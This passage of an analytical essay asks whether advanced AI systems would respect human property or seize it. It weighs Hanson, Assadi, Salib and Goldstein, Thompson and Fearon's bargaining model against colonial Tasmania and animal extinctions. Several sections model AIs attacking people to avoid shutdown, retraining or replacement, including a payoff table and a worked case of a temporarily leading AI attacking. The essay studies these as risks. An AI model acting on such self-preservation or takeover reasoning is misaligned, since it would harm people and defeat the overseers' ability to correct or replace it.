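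A government that seized the wealth of people over 70 might next seize the wealth of people over 60, or of anyone else who was rich and outnumbered. Fear of such a precedent could stop AI systems from robbing people, even if they felt nothing for people and could organise well enough to do it, but only if some of the systems thought they might be next.

Retired people are not completely safe. In Russia in 1992, prices rose about twenty-five-fold and wiped out the savings of millions of pensioners. Younger workers lost their savings too, but they had a better chance of earning new income. An economy run by AI could similarly impoverish people through inflation or rising land and energy prices, even if they still legally owned everything they had before.

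### Groups that had no property rights

The fear of being next did not save the Cherokees' land, and it has failed to protect other groups too. Under English common law, a married woman's money and movable goods became her husband's, and he controlled her land. Parliament did not dismantle most of this system until 1870 and 1882, after Britain had become the world's leading industrial economy. Men could invest with confidence because they did not expect the rules for wives to be applied to them. Enslaved people in the American South were also unprotected, and had no legal right to own anything.

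Expropriation frightens bystanders when they can't tell where it will stop, or when they have money tied up with the victims. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, gives an example from Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. Lenders could not recover their money from a merchant once he was in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese in general.

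People who owned shares in AI-run companies, and who borrowed from and lent to many AI systems, would be more like those merchants than like English wives, because robbing them would hurt their business partners. But the line between humans and AIs is at least as easy to see as the line between wives and husbands, so an AI could be fairly sure which side it was on.

People in a dominant group sometimes sympathized with people outside it. Rich English fathers used trusts to keep their daughters' property from sons-in-law long before Parliament changed the law for everyone. They cared about their daughters and also wanted to keep the wealth in the family. AI systems would have no human relatives, though they might have human customers and co-owners.

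### Law before values

In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared people's future with retirement. He argued that someone choosing a country to retire to would not worry much about its inhabitants' values, but would want low prices and inhabitants who obeyed the law and did not rob each other. He thought people should judge future robots in the same way. Once robots became vastly more capable, people would have few skills to sell and would mainly need the robots to respect their property. If robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned. Hanson therefore thought it more important to preserve a good shared law than to give robots the right values.

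Most of this depends on robots using the same law for people as for themselves. Assadi, who cites Hanson's post, tries to explain why they would. He thinks AI systems that owned property would fear being robbed next if they robbed people, just as other Americans would if they robbed Alaska. The AI systems would also have something to lose in a revolt.

His main evidence of what happens when property becomes insecure is Soviet Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and took food from peasants by force. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of the two largest cities by almost 60 per cent. Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years. Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must explain part of the collapse.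 And the Bolsheviks took property from a large part of the population. The case shows that a modern economy can't work if hardly anyone's property is safe, but it provides little evidence about what happens when only one small group's property is unsafe.

Assadi also argues that respect for property does not come from instinct. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherers made successful hunters share their kills. They ridiculed and shunned those who refused, and sometimes killed them. If people learned to respect property because large economies need it, AI systems could respect it for the same reason without having human feelings. But the hunter-gatherers' rule was also stable, and it let the group take what its most productive member had, so a focal point can also form around taking property.

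Like Salib and Goldstein, Assadi wants AI systems to own property, but his argument, unlike theirs, doesn't require AIs to want human labour. He imagines people living entirely on rents and dividends, like retired people today, with their property safe because seizing it would make everyone else's less secure. He also argues that letting AIs keep their wages would give companies more reason to solve alignment, because a company would recover the cost of building an AI only if the AI wanted to pay it back.

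### Three ways the focal point could fail

Assadi identifies three situations in which AIs would do better to abandon the existing system. One, which he thinks unlikely, is a sudden explosion in capability that leaves a single AI able to defeat everyone else.

AIs might also become so good at coordinating that they didn't need property rules. People use these rules to settle who may use what without negotiating each time. AIs that could settle such questions directly could divide up human wealth and rely on one another to stop there. Assadi doubts that they would coordinate that well. Whether rival systems would unite is a separate dispute.

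Or AIs might adopt a rule that only AIs can own things. This is the most worrying of the three possibilities, because the history of English wives shows that such a rule can last for centuries alongside a thriving economy. Assadi proposes letting AIs own property early, while they still work in mixed organisations with people. He thinks denying them rights would make the division between humans and AIs more obvious and give every AI a grievance against every human. He notes that rebels in slave revolts often killed free people indiscriminately. He may be right that shared rights would delay an AI-only rule. But a group that gains rights can then vote to deny them to others, as poorer white men did in several American states in the early nineteenth century, when they gained the vote and free Black men lost it.

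Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that AIs might draw a different line, protecting the property rights only of those who still contributed. Property rights are useful because they encourage owners to do useful things, he said, and by assumption people would no longer be doing any. A hard-working AI would be in a different position from an idle human, whereas Americans outside Alaska are in much the same position as Alaskans.

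Assadi replied that the weakest AIs would object to a rule that lets useful agents rob those that are not. He imagined three grades of AI, all more capable than people. The lowest grade still has work to do, but newer systems will eventually make it obsolete too, and it will then want to live on its savings. That prospect gives it a reason to oppose the rule, as the expectation of growing old does for a young worker. Assadi did not want to rely too heavily on the comparison with retired people, because human societies have special norms about the old.

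His reply works only if AIs expect to become obsolete. Filan suggested that developers might design them to keep upgrading. Assadi asked why people could not upgrade too, perhaps as digital copies of human brains. Filan thought AIs would have an advantage because developers can build them to be easy to modify, whereas the human brain was not designed for modification. If he is right, the weakest AIs might prefer to spend the proceeds of human property on their own upgrades.

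Filan then supposed that the best AIs did 60 per cent of all work, knew that nothing would ever replace them, and could kill everyone else. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same wages once they had seen what happened to people. Filan replied that the strong AIs could fill the weaker ones' computers with copies of themselves. They would therefore gain more from conquest than people do, because people can't turn captured land into more of themselves so quickly. Assadi said that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could wreck theirs before anyone captured them. Both accepted that nobody yet knows how hard valuable computers will be to break. Either way, the threat to wreck the computers protects weak AIs better than it protects retired humans, because AIs would be running the data centre even if humans owned it.

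It is also unclear why anyone would build AIs that could keep their own earnings. Filan said that if companies could train an AI to hand over its wages, they could probably train it to do whatever they wanted, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi thinks the first such AIs will be easy to align but later generations may drift from the intended values, and he wants the legal system ready before they do. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in continued AI progress.

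### How much the weaker side can keep

Matthew Barnett has argued that AIs would have reason to avoid war because it destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Both could do better by agreeing to the likely result without fighting and dividing what they saved. This doesn't require either side to be kind. The political scientist James Fearon set out the argument in 1995 in a model that is now standard in economics and political science.

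Suppose that two sides are disputing resources worth 1 in total. The stronger side would win a war with probability p and take everything, and fighting would cost it c. On average, war gives it:

p − c

It will therefore accept any deal that gives it at least that much. The weaker side can keep whatever is left, which is at most:

1 − p + c

If the stronger side has a 90 per cent chance of winning and would lose 10 per cent of the total by fighting, war is worth 80 per cent of the total to it, so the weaker side can keep up to 20 per cent. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent and its loss from fighting falls to 1 per cent of the total, the weaker side can keep at most 2 per cent. Both sides still prefer a deal to a war, so peace may hold throughout while the weaker side's share shrinks by nine-tenths.

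The 0.02 is an upper limit. The weaker side would win a war with probability 1 − p, and if it also lost c by fighting, its expected gain from war would be zero in either example. It would therefore accept almost any offer, and a stronger side that bargained hard could leave it with close to zero.

Salib and Goldstein give a more balanced example, in which each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of everything. Each side then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so avoiding war leaves an extra 20 per cent for them to share.

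People with a small share of the economy would not necessarily be poor. If AI made the economy ten times larger, 2 per cent of the new total would equal 20 per cent of the old one. People might live as well as before, or better if growth continued. But they would have little influence over what happened to the other 98 per cent, so they could be what Bales calls disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

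The weaker side could also try to make war more damaging to the stronger side. With p at 0.99, raising c from 0.01 to 0.3 would let people keep up to 0.31. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, since AIs would need those chips more than people would. This is risky because the system could go off by mistake, and an AI would have a strong reason to disable it first.

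The model explains why war is wasteful but not why wars happen. One cause is that a side can hide its strength. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose broad privacy rights for AIs, because AIs could use those rights to develop new capabilities in secret. Another cause is that the balance of power may be about to change.

### When a lead will not last

A deal has to survive after one side grows stronger. Suppose that people could defeat an AI today with probability 0.6, at a cost of 0.1, but expect it to be almost unbeatable within a few years. Attacking now is worth 0.5 of everything to them. If they wait, they can keep at most 0.02 of what is produced after the change. Suppose also that a tenth of all the value in dispute arrives before the change and nine-tenths after it. The AI could hand over everything in the first period, and people would still end up with only:

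0.1 + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.118

People would do better to attack while the AI was still weak, even though both sides might prefer a permanent even split. The AI could promise one, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was strong. Salib and Goldstein call this version of the commitment problem the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

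An AI could be caught in the same way. Suppose it is ahead of every rival, but its developer will release a better system in six months. If it values success at 1, gives an attack only a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, and expects to lose 0.1 by attacking, then an attack is worth 0.2 to it. If it expects only 0.05 from waiting, attacking is the better option, even though it will probably fail. A temporary lead can therefore be more dangerous than a secure one, because an AI that was sure to stay ahead could wait without losing its chance. The Mamluks who killed Turanshah were in a similar position, since he had told them he would replace them.

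The argument depends on the AI's goals. An AI has no reason to hurry if it does not mind being replaced or if its successor will pursue the same goals. The argument also assumes that the AI knows how long its lead will last and how likely an attack is to work. A failed attempt would probably alert people to the danger, which would hurt the chances of any later AI with similar goals.

Property could remove some of the pressure, because an AI would lose less by being overtaken if it could put its earnings into a fund and trust people to spend the fund on its goals after they had switched it off. Like retired people, it would rely on others to honour its claims once it could no longer defend them. People could build that trust by first keeping such promises to weaker systems.

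### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AIs

Salib and Goldstein think people and AIs could fight even without a shift in power. Their argument concerns AIs that have somewhat different goals from people, can plan around what people will do, and might win a fight, but not without risk. The company that owned such an AI would want to switch it off or retrain it, because a version with better-aligned goals would be worth more, and the law would support the company. The AI would expect this and want to disable people first.

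The AIs and people can each attack or ignore the other. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

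The numbers are invented, but they reflect four assumptions: a winning attacker gains what the other side would have used, fighting destroys resources, attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. The model also treats humanity as a single player and AIs as another. Part of the paper's justification is that copies of one system might act as one. Treating people as a single player is harder to justify, because a company that wants to retire a faulty system is not trying to fight all AIs, and some people might side with the system.

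Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect people to switch them off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would help much. In one version of the game, people who exploit AIs must leave them with 1,500 and keep 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would be possible, because people would need more than 3,000 to prefer it and the AIs more than 1,000.

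The paper argues that contract and property rights are more promising. A treaty against war would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a war, but courts could enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could act against either side if it cheated. If each trade is worth 3 to each party, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than 5,000, which is more than a successful attack would bring.

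That calculation leaves out discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only mean that more trades were needed. But discounting can make peace impossible, however many trades there are. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the parties trade every day, the AI has to value gains a year from now at about 80 per cent or more of gains today. If they trade once a year, it has to value them at more than 99.94 per cent. Contracts do most for peace when trade is frequent and neither side expects it to end soon.

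Even then, peace is not certain, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still its best choice. But this is now only a coordination problem, and the authors think a law giving AIs rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. The article cites a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the great powers of Europe traded heavily with each other in 1914 and still went to war.

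### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade keeps the peace in this model only while people have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after AIs become better at everything, because of comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant even though she is faster. An AI might likewise hire people to maintain its servers because its own time is too valuable.

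An AI could copy itself, so the amount of work it could do would be limited by something other than time. If the limit was chips, people would be useful because they can work without using any. If the limit was energy, people might not be useful, because they need energy too. The AI would then get more from a power station by running more copies of itself than by keeping its workers alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the power and let people starve, but they suggest that a more capable AI might end the shortage, for instance by developing fusion power.

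They also accept that rights would make no difference to an AI strong enough to win without risk. A weaker AI might use its earnings to become that strong, so rights could postpone a war and make it worse. To prevent this, they would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and fine those that tried. These rules would have to work on AIs that people found hard to control, and that difficulty is the reason for giving them rights.

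### When a superintelligence would trade or steal

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson considers an AI that is far stronger than people and gives their welfare no weight. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it.

If governments can still punish the AI, it will trade rather than steal as long as the threat of punishment is credible. The threat is credible when punishing a theft would harm people less than leaving it unpunished. Thompson notes that people might therefore tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

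He then supposes that several equally strong AIs control different areas and that nobody can punish them. If one steals too much, people can move their production to the area of another that takes less. An AI that cares enough about the future will therefore take only part of what people produce. This assumes that the AIs compete for people instead of agreeing to divide them up, and that people can leave. People who left could take their skills and some machinery but not their land, and a retired person whose wealth was a house would lose most of it by leaving.

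If one AI controls everything, people can't leave. Thompson argues that it would still have reason to tax them moderately, because people who lose everything stop producing. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later period from a ruined population, and T what it could collect every period in tax. Let δ be how much it values the next period compared with this one. It taxes if:

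δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what it gives up now by not taking everything, and the left-hand side is what it would lose later if it did. If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, it taxes when δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67.

Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they don't age and can keep backups. Some researchers propose making AIs short-sighted to keep them from seeking power, but he warns that this could make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder. Patience also depends on security, so an AI that expects its lead to be temporary may steal even if it cares equally about every period. If it thought it had an even chance of being replaced before the next period, its δ would be 0.5 and it would steal.

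In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so people produce just enough to live on and there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. He borrows this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He suggests this situation could arise when many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, but his model leaves out the possibility that another AI could then steal the advance payment, or the zinc before delivery.

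Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. That is too optimistic, because his model also assumes that the AI will keep wanting what people produce. He bases this assumption on comparative advantage, as Salib and Goldstein do. If the AI could get more zinc by putting its own machines on people's land, patience would give it no reason to keep the people there. Avoiding the worst outcome is also a low standard, because an AI that taxes everyone and that nobody can resist has already taken over.

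Thompson says his reasoning also covers slavery. A patient AI that owned people would feed them and treat their illnesses if this raised their output over time. But cheap replacements removed that incentive in Saint-Domingue, and an AI that could build a robot for less than the cost of feeding a worker would have the same reason to let the worker die. Retired people would be even less safe in this model, because they would have no output to withhold.

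## The widest gaps: colonial Tasmania and other species

Shared laws, a shared language and often family ties help protect retired people from the workers who could rob them. Aboriginal Tasmanians had almost no such protection when British colonists arrived in 1803. Within about thirty years, most Aboriginal Tasmanians were dead and they had lost nearly all their land. Assadi considers this the most plausible case he knows of a conqueror taking everything and benefiting from it. Animals have even less protection, and people who expect superintelligence to be dangerous often compare humanity's position with theirs.

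### Two populations on one island

When 49 colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803, the sea had separated it from the Australian mainland for about 10,000 years. *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements 2013) estimates that about 3,500 people already lived on the island, or some 70 for each colonist. *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803-1876* (Taylor) estimates 6,000. The Aboriginal Tasmanians lived in bands of thirty to eighty people that moved around the country and spoke different dialects. Some bands were at war with each other, and nobody had authority over them all.

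Few colonists went into the interior in the first decade. Then the British government began granting land to emigrants with money and assigning them convicts to work it, and by 1824 the colony had 12,313 people. Their sheep spread across the eastern grasslands, where Aboriginal bands hunted. Clements estimates that colonists outnumbered Aboriginal people by about 100 to one at the height of the war that followed.

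Both sides in the Black War (1824–1831) fought by ambush, with colonists attacking Aboriginal camps at night and Aboriginal fighters attacking huts by day. Clements thinks one important cause was the shortage of European women, which led frontier men to seize Aboriginal women. Aboriginal people fought to resist the invasion, to avenge such attacks, and to get food and blankets. In 1828 Governor George Arthur authorised colonists to use violence to drive Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. *Black War*, a reference entry, notes that the limits on this violence were unclear and hard to enforce. Arthur declared martial law that November. In 1830 he sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the country in a long line to trap the remaining bands, but they captured only two people.

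Talks ended the war. From 1830, George Augustus Robinson, a Hobart builder, travelled the island with Aboriginal envoys, persuading the bands to stop fighting. At the end of 1831 he reached the last 26 people of two groups that had fought especially hard. According to The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War*, one of their leaders, Tongerlongerter, had cut off and cauterised his own arm after a bullet shattered it. The 26 agreed to stop fighting, and the government then shipped them to an island in Bass Strait. Taylor counts just over 100 people living in exile by 1835. Many of the exiles later died of respiratory disease.

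Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, although the British declared them extinct in 1876. Aboriginal women had children with sealers on the Bass Strait islands, and other families also survived. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

### How they died

Historians agree that the population collapsed but not on how many people each cause killed. So That We Remember's *December 14* reproduces an extract from Clements's later book, in which he counts 219 colonists and 260 Aboriginal people reported killed in the east between 1824 and 1831. He thinks the true Aboriginal figure was nearer 600, out of about 1,000 people living there when the war began. That would mean colonists killed an average of almost 14 per cent of them a year over eight years. Keith Windschuttle, who has criticised most other historians of the subject, denies that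 there was a war at all.

The timing is also in dispute. James Boyce has argued that officials compiled the surviving records to justify martial law, and that the records obscure how many of the victims, a majority, had died before it was declared in November 1828. Lyndall Ryan, reviewing Clements's book in The Conversation's *Noted works*, agrees that colonists did most of the killing before then. If so, most of the victims died before the government formally treated them as enemies, in attacks by stockmen and soldiers it barely controlled.

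Disease is the largest unknown. According to *Impact of introduced disease into Tasmanian Aboriginal populations*, smallpox may have killed up to half the Aboriginal population of the mainland. No record shows it reaching Tasmania. Taylor says other introduced diseases may have killed many people, but that nobody knows how many. The higher the population was in 1803, the more of its decline historians have to explain by disease, unrecorded killing or falling births, because even Clements's higher estimate of deaths in the war is in the hundreds.

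### The supposed loss of technology

Assadi writes that the islanders gradually lost almost all their technology after the sea rose, until they resembled people from half a million years ago. He says some anthropologists think they even forgot how to make fire, though others dispute this.

Aboriginal Tasmanians did have the simplest toolkit of any modern people, as Clements confirms, and they had stopped making some tools their ancestors used. But he regards this as adaptation, since the island was a fairly easy place to live and people dropped equipment they no longer needed. Their economy became more intensive during the 2,000 years before the British came, which is hard to reconcile with a long decline. They also had watercraft, rock art and a complex religious life. Some observers described them striking fire from stone. The belief that they could not make fire rests mainly on colonists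 who saw them carrying burning sticks, a sensible practice in a wet country.

Aboriginal Tasmanians were as intelligent as the colonists and learned quickly from them. The Tasmanians had never seen a dog before 1803, but within a few years they were hunting with packs of them. The capability gap was therefore one of tools, numbers and organisation, as it was in Mexico and Egypt, though wider.

### Did taking everything pay?

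Assadi gives two reasons why Tasmania differs from Alaska or British India: the difference in sophistication was enormous, and the British had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. The colonists had little to gain by leaving the bands in place, because they wanted the land and convicts supplied the labour. Lenders in London had no money tied up in the Aboriginal bands, and sheep farmers did not think they would be the next to lose their land.

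The profits and the risks of taking the land went to different people. Clements describes a group of around 200 large landowners who came to dominate the island's farming within a few years. Many of them lived partly or wholly in town, while the convicts and former convicts who worked for them did most of the colonists' killing and dying. A shepherd transported from England for theft gained much less from the land than his employer did, and he might die of a spear wound.

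It is also unclear that the British gained more by taking everything than they would have by taking most of it. Arthur himself later wrote that they should have made a treaty at the start. Robinson's talks weaken Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible, since bands without a common ruler could still make agreements one at a time. Enforcement was the harder problem. The governor could not stop his own stockmen from attacking people he had promised to protect, and once the bands had given up fighting, they could not hold him to his promises.

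The rest of Australia is a problem for Assadi's view that the stronger side takes more where the difference in sophistication is greater. Aboriginal people on the mainland had more elaborate tools than the Tasmanians, yet Reynolds (2012), in *The Black War*, says that many of their nations met a similar fate, and that the continent's size has helped to obscure this. Historians' rough average for Australia is ten Aboriginal deaths for each colonist killed. In Tasmania, the ratio was below three to one, even on Clements's higher estimate. The Tasmanians therefore fought more effectively than the mainlanders despite having simpler tools, though this did not save them.

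Clements compares the Aboriginal Tasmanians as guerrillas with the Māori of New Zealand, who had guns and forts. The Māori also lost most of their land, but they survived in far larger numbers and had seats in the colonial parliament from 1867. They had chiefs who could sign a treaty with Britain in 1840, when they still vastly outnumbered the settlers. Aboriginal Tasmanians had also outnumbered the colonists at first, but by the time the main war began the colony had twelve thousand people and more were arriving every year. Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that a small force can overpower a large population. It is relevant to what a stronger group may do once it has grown large and needs nothing from the people in its way.

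### Large mammals and Neanderthals

Humans now clearly dominate other animals. Farm animals together weigh more than ten times as much as all wild mammals. People still disagree about how much of the earlier damage to other species humans caused.

Australia lost every land mammal heavier than about 100 kilograms, probably within some thousands of years of people arriving. The Americas lost their mammoths and giant ground sloths around the end of the last ice age, not long after people spread across them. Those who blame climate point out that temperatures were changing sharply in the Americas at the time, and that archaeologists have found few sites in Australia where people killed large animals. Those who blame hunting reply that the same animals had survived earlier swings in climate. Africa's large animals had always lived alongside humans and their ancestors, and most of them survived.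 New Zealand is the clearest case, because its giant flightless birds, the moa, died out within about two centuries of human settlement, when the climate was fairly stable.

Hunting seems likely to have been a major cause of extinction in many places, with climate adding to the losses. The hunting need not have been intensive. A female mammoth probably had one calf every few years, so hunters who killed slightly more than the herds could replace would have wiped them out over many generations. Each hunter might have noticed only that mammoths were scarcer than his grandfather had described.

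Neanderthals are a closer comparison in one respect, since they were another kind of human and competed with our ancestors for the same food. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans entered Europe. Possible causes include unstable climate, competition, new diseases, violence, and inbreeding in groups that were already small. Archaeologists have found very little direct evidence that modern humans killed them. The two groups also had children together, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. This makes Neanderthals a weak example of extermination, even though they died out as a separate group.

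As human power has grown, human treatment of animals has worsened in some ways and improved in others. Whalers with explosive harpoons nearly destroyed several species of great whale, but most countries stopped commercial whaling in 1986, even though ships and sonar were better than ever. By then people had substitutes for whale oil, and many had come to care about whales. Pigs and chickens have received much less consideration, because people still want to eat them. Once people were able to wipe out whales, the whales' survival depended on human wants and sympathies.

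### Did intelligence give humans this power?

Introductions to AI risk often say that humans rule other species because humans are smarter, so a machine smarter than humans would rule us. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, disputes the premise. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he has inherited the discoveries of millions of other people and lives among institutions that coordinate their work.

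Intelligence doesn't seem to bring overwhelming power within one society either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which isn't enough to let them rule others. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians. She concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than a person would not soon invent weapons better than those of a whole society. It would have to draw on the same shared knowledge as everyone else. If people denied it wages, rights and positions of authority, it might gain little power from its work.

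Vinding takes a similar view of technology in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argues that people make new tools with an enormous collection of existing ones, and quotes the writer Ramez Naam's remark that greater-than-human intelligences are already all around us. These intelligences drive science forward in ways that no individual could.

The human cases mostly support Grace's argument. The colonists in Tasmania were no cleverer than the people they displaced, and most would have starved in the bush without supplies. They won with ships, muskets, sheep and a steady flow of emigrants. Cortés likewise relied heavily on gunpowder he had not invented and ships that other people sent.

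One reply is that culture depends on individual minds. In 1931 two American psychologists raised a young chimpanzee named Gua alongside their baby son. She learned to use a spoon and obey commands, but never to speak. Chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions of years and have accumulated very little technology. A difference between brains, perhaps a fairly small one, seems to have let our ancestors build up knowledge when other apes could not. If so, another such difference could make things possible that nobody can predict by comparing people with slightly different IQs. But it might not, because humans have already gone from hardly any shared knowledge to a great deal, and an AI could not repeat that step.

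Grace also weakens her own argument by pointing out that an AI, unlike Alice, starts out able to read much of what Bob's society has written down. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. If so, they may be in a stronger position than the simple argument from intelligence suggests. But some knowledge exists only in habits, workshops and factories, and an AI would still need access to these.

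So her argument is a good reason to doubt that one moderately superhuman system, working alone, would soon overpower everyone. It is much less reassuring about AI systems that work together and have access to laboratories and machinery.

### Ants, horses and the limits of trade

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) attributes this to our inability to communicate with them. Ants could do things worth trading for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops, looking for leaks behind walls, or leaving the house when asked.

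She estimates the price. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which would cost about $3 if the food were sugar. She allows $5 to make the job attractive. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, which is more than she expects to fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. The deal would benefit both sides, but people can't communicate it to the ants, and an ant might not remember the terms five minutes later.

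AI systems can already talk to people, so this barrier would not exist. Grace expects people to be useful to a powerful AI for some time, if only by getting out of its way when asked, which might be easier for the AI than removing them. She accepts that ants can do things that humans can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that humans do.

The animals that understand us best have gained little from communicating with us. Dogs and horses follow spoken commands and work for rewards, but people own them, breed them and decide when they die. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. A horse that could speak might have bargained for better treatment once it was no longer needed for work, but it would still have needed pasture that its owner could use for something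 else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes a similar point about comparative advantage. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes him as saying that the principle does not guarantee that Europeans would do best by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land might be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners could produce on it. The post's author added in a later review that nobody has to pay people they can rob or force to work.

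*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a numerical example of this. Suppose an AI wants cat videos and can make 500 with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person makes 100 a day, the AI could make 50,000 with the same energy. If the world were to end after that day, according to the post, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. This holds only if the AI would lose almost nothing if it failed. If people would switch it off after a failed attempt, and it otherwise expected to make many more videos, it would need much better odds. The post concludes that comparative advantage leads to trade only where something else already protects the weaker side.

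Tasmania supports this reply to Grace. Some Aboriginal people spoke English, and Robinson's envoys could explain each side's terms to the other, yet the bands still lost the grasslands. But on the coast, where sealers were few and had no use for pasture, bands traded them kangaroo skins for dogs, flour and tobacco. The sealers also relied on the hunting skills of Aboriginal women, many of whom they abducted and beat. The capability gap was the same as inland, but the sealers needed Aboriginal people's skills, and more of those people's descendants survived.

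### Gradual decline or sudden break

A wider gap seems to weaken restraint gradually, but the results for the weaker side can still be sudden. In Fearon's bargaining model, if the stronger side's chance of winning rises from 95 to 97 per cent and its loss from fighting falls from 2 per cent of the total to 1, the most the weaker side can keep falls from 7 per cent to 4. If the weaker side needs 5 per cent to feed itself, these small changes mean it can no longer survive.

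In colonial Tasmania, an Aboriginal band that lost part of its hunting ground could move to the rest, until sheep and armed shepherds occupied most of the grassland. Moving was especially hard if the band's neighbours were enemies. If AI systems kept taking more land and energy, people might similarly notice only a slow loss of wealth until they could no longer afford food.

The stronger side's needs can also change abruptly. Settlers were not much more capable than the sealers who traded with the hunters, but they wanted land and had no reason to keep hunters on it. Tractors removed the main reason for keeping so many horses, though they did not make people much more powerful relative to horses. If AI systems stopped needing human work within a few years, people could lose the protection of being needed just as quickly, whether or not the gap in intelligence had changed.

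It is harder to say how much a shared law would help, because none of the cases with the widest gaps had one that worked. Tasmania came closest. The British regarded Aboriginal people as subjects of the king, and Arthur's government put up painted boards showing that it would hang either a colonist who killed an Aboriginal man or an Aboriginal man who killed a colonist. The courts hanged four Aboriginal men in 1825 and 1826, but they hanged no colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. Witnesses were scarce on the frontier, and judges generally would not hear Aboriginal testimony because they did not think non-Christians could swear a binding oath.

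The law did little for Aboriginal people because they could not bring cases, and the colonists who could had little reason to. Laws against animal cruelty have worked somewhat better, even though animals cannot understand them, because some people care enough to prosecute others. A common language lets two sides make a bargain, but someone strong enough still has to enforce it.

AI systems learn from human writing and start out under human law, so they have much more in common with people than the colonists had with the Aboriginal bands. This advantage over the Tasmanian case will last longest if people keep the power to enforce the law, or if enough AI systems are willing to enforce it against others. Governor Arthur wanted his colonists to show more restraint than they did, but he governed from Hobart and had little power to enforce it on armed shepherds who were days away.

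## A large population of AI copies

The British colony in Tasmania grew from 49 people to more than 12,000 in about two decades, and by then the Aboriginal bands had no realistic chance of driving the settlers out. A population of AI systems could grow much faster, because a developer that has trained one system can copy it onto as many computers as it can afford. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that this could make AI dangerous even if no single system were cleverer than a skilled person. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, then asks whether they could win.

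### Karnofsky's calculation

Developers train an AI system once, which takes an enormous number of calculations, and then run it, which takes far fewer. When training ends, they can use the same computers to run copies of the system.

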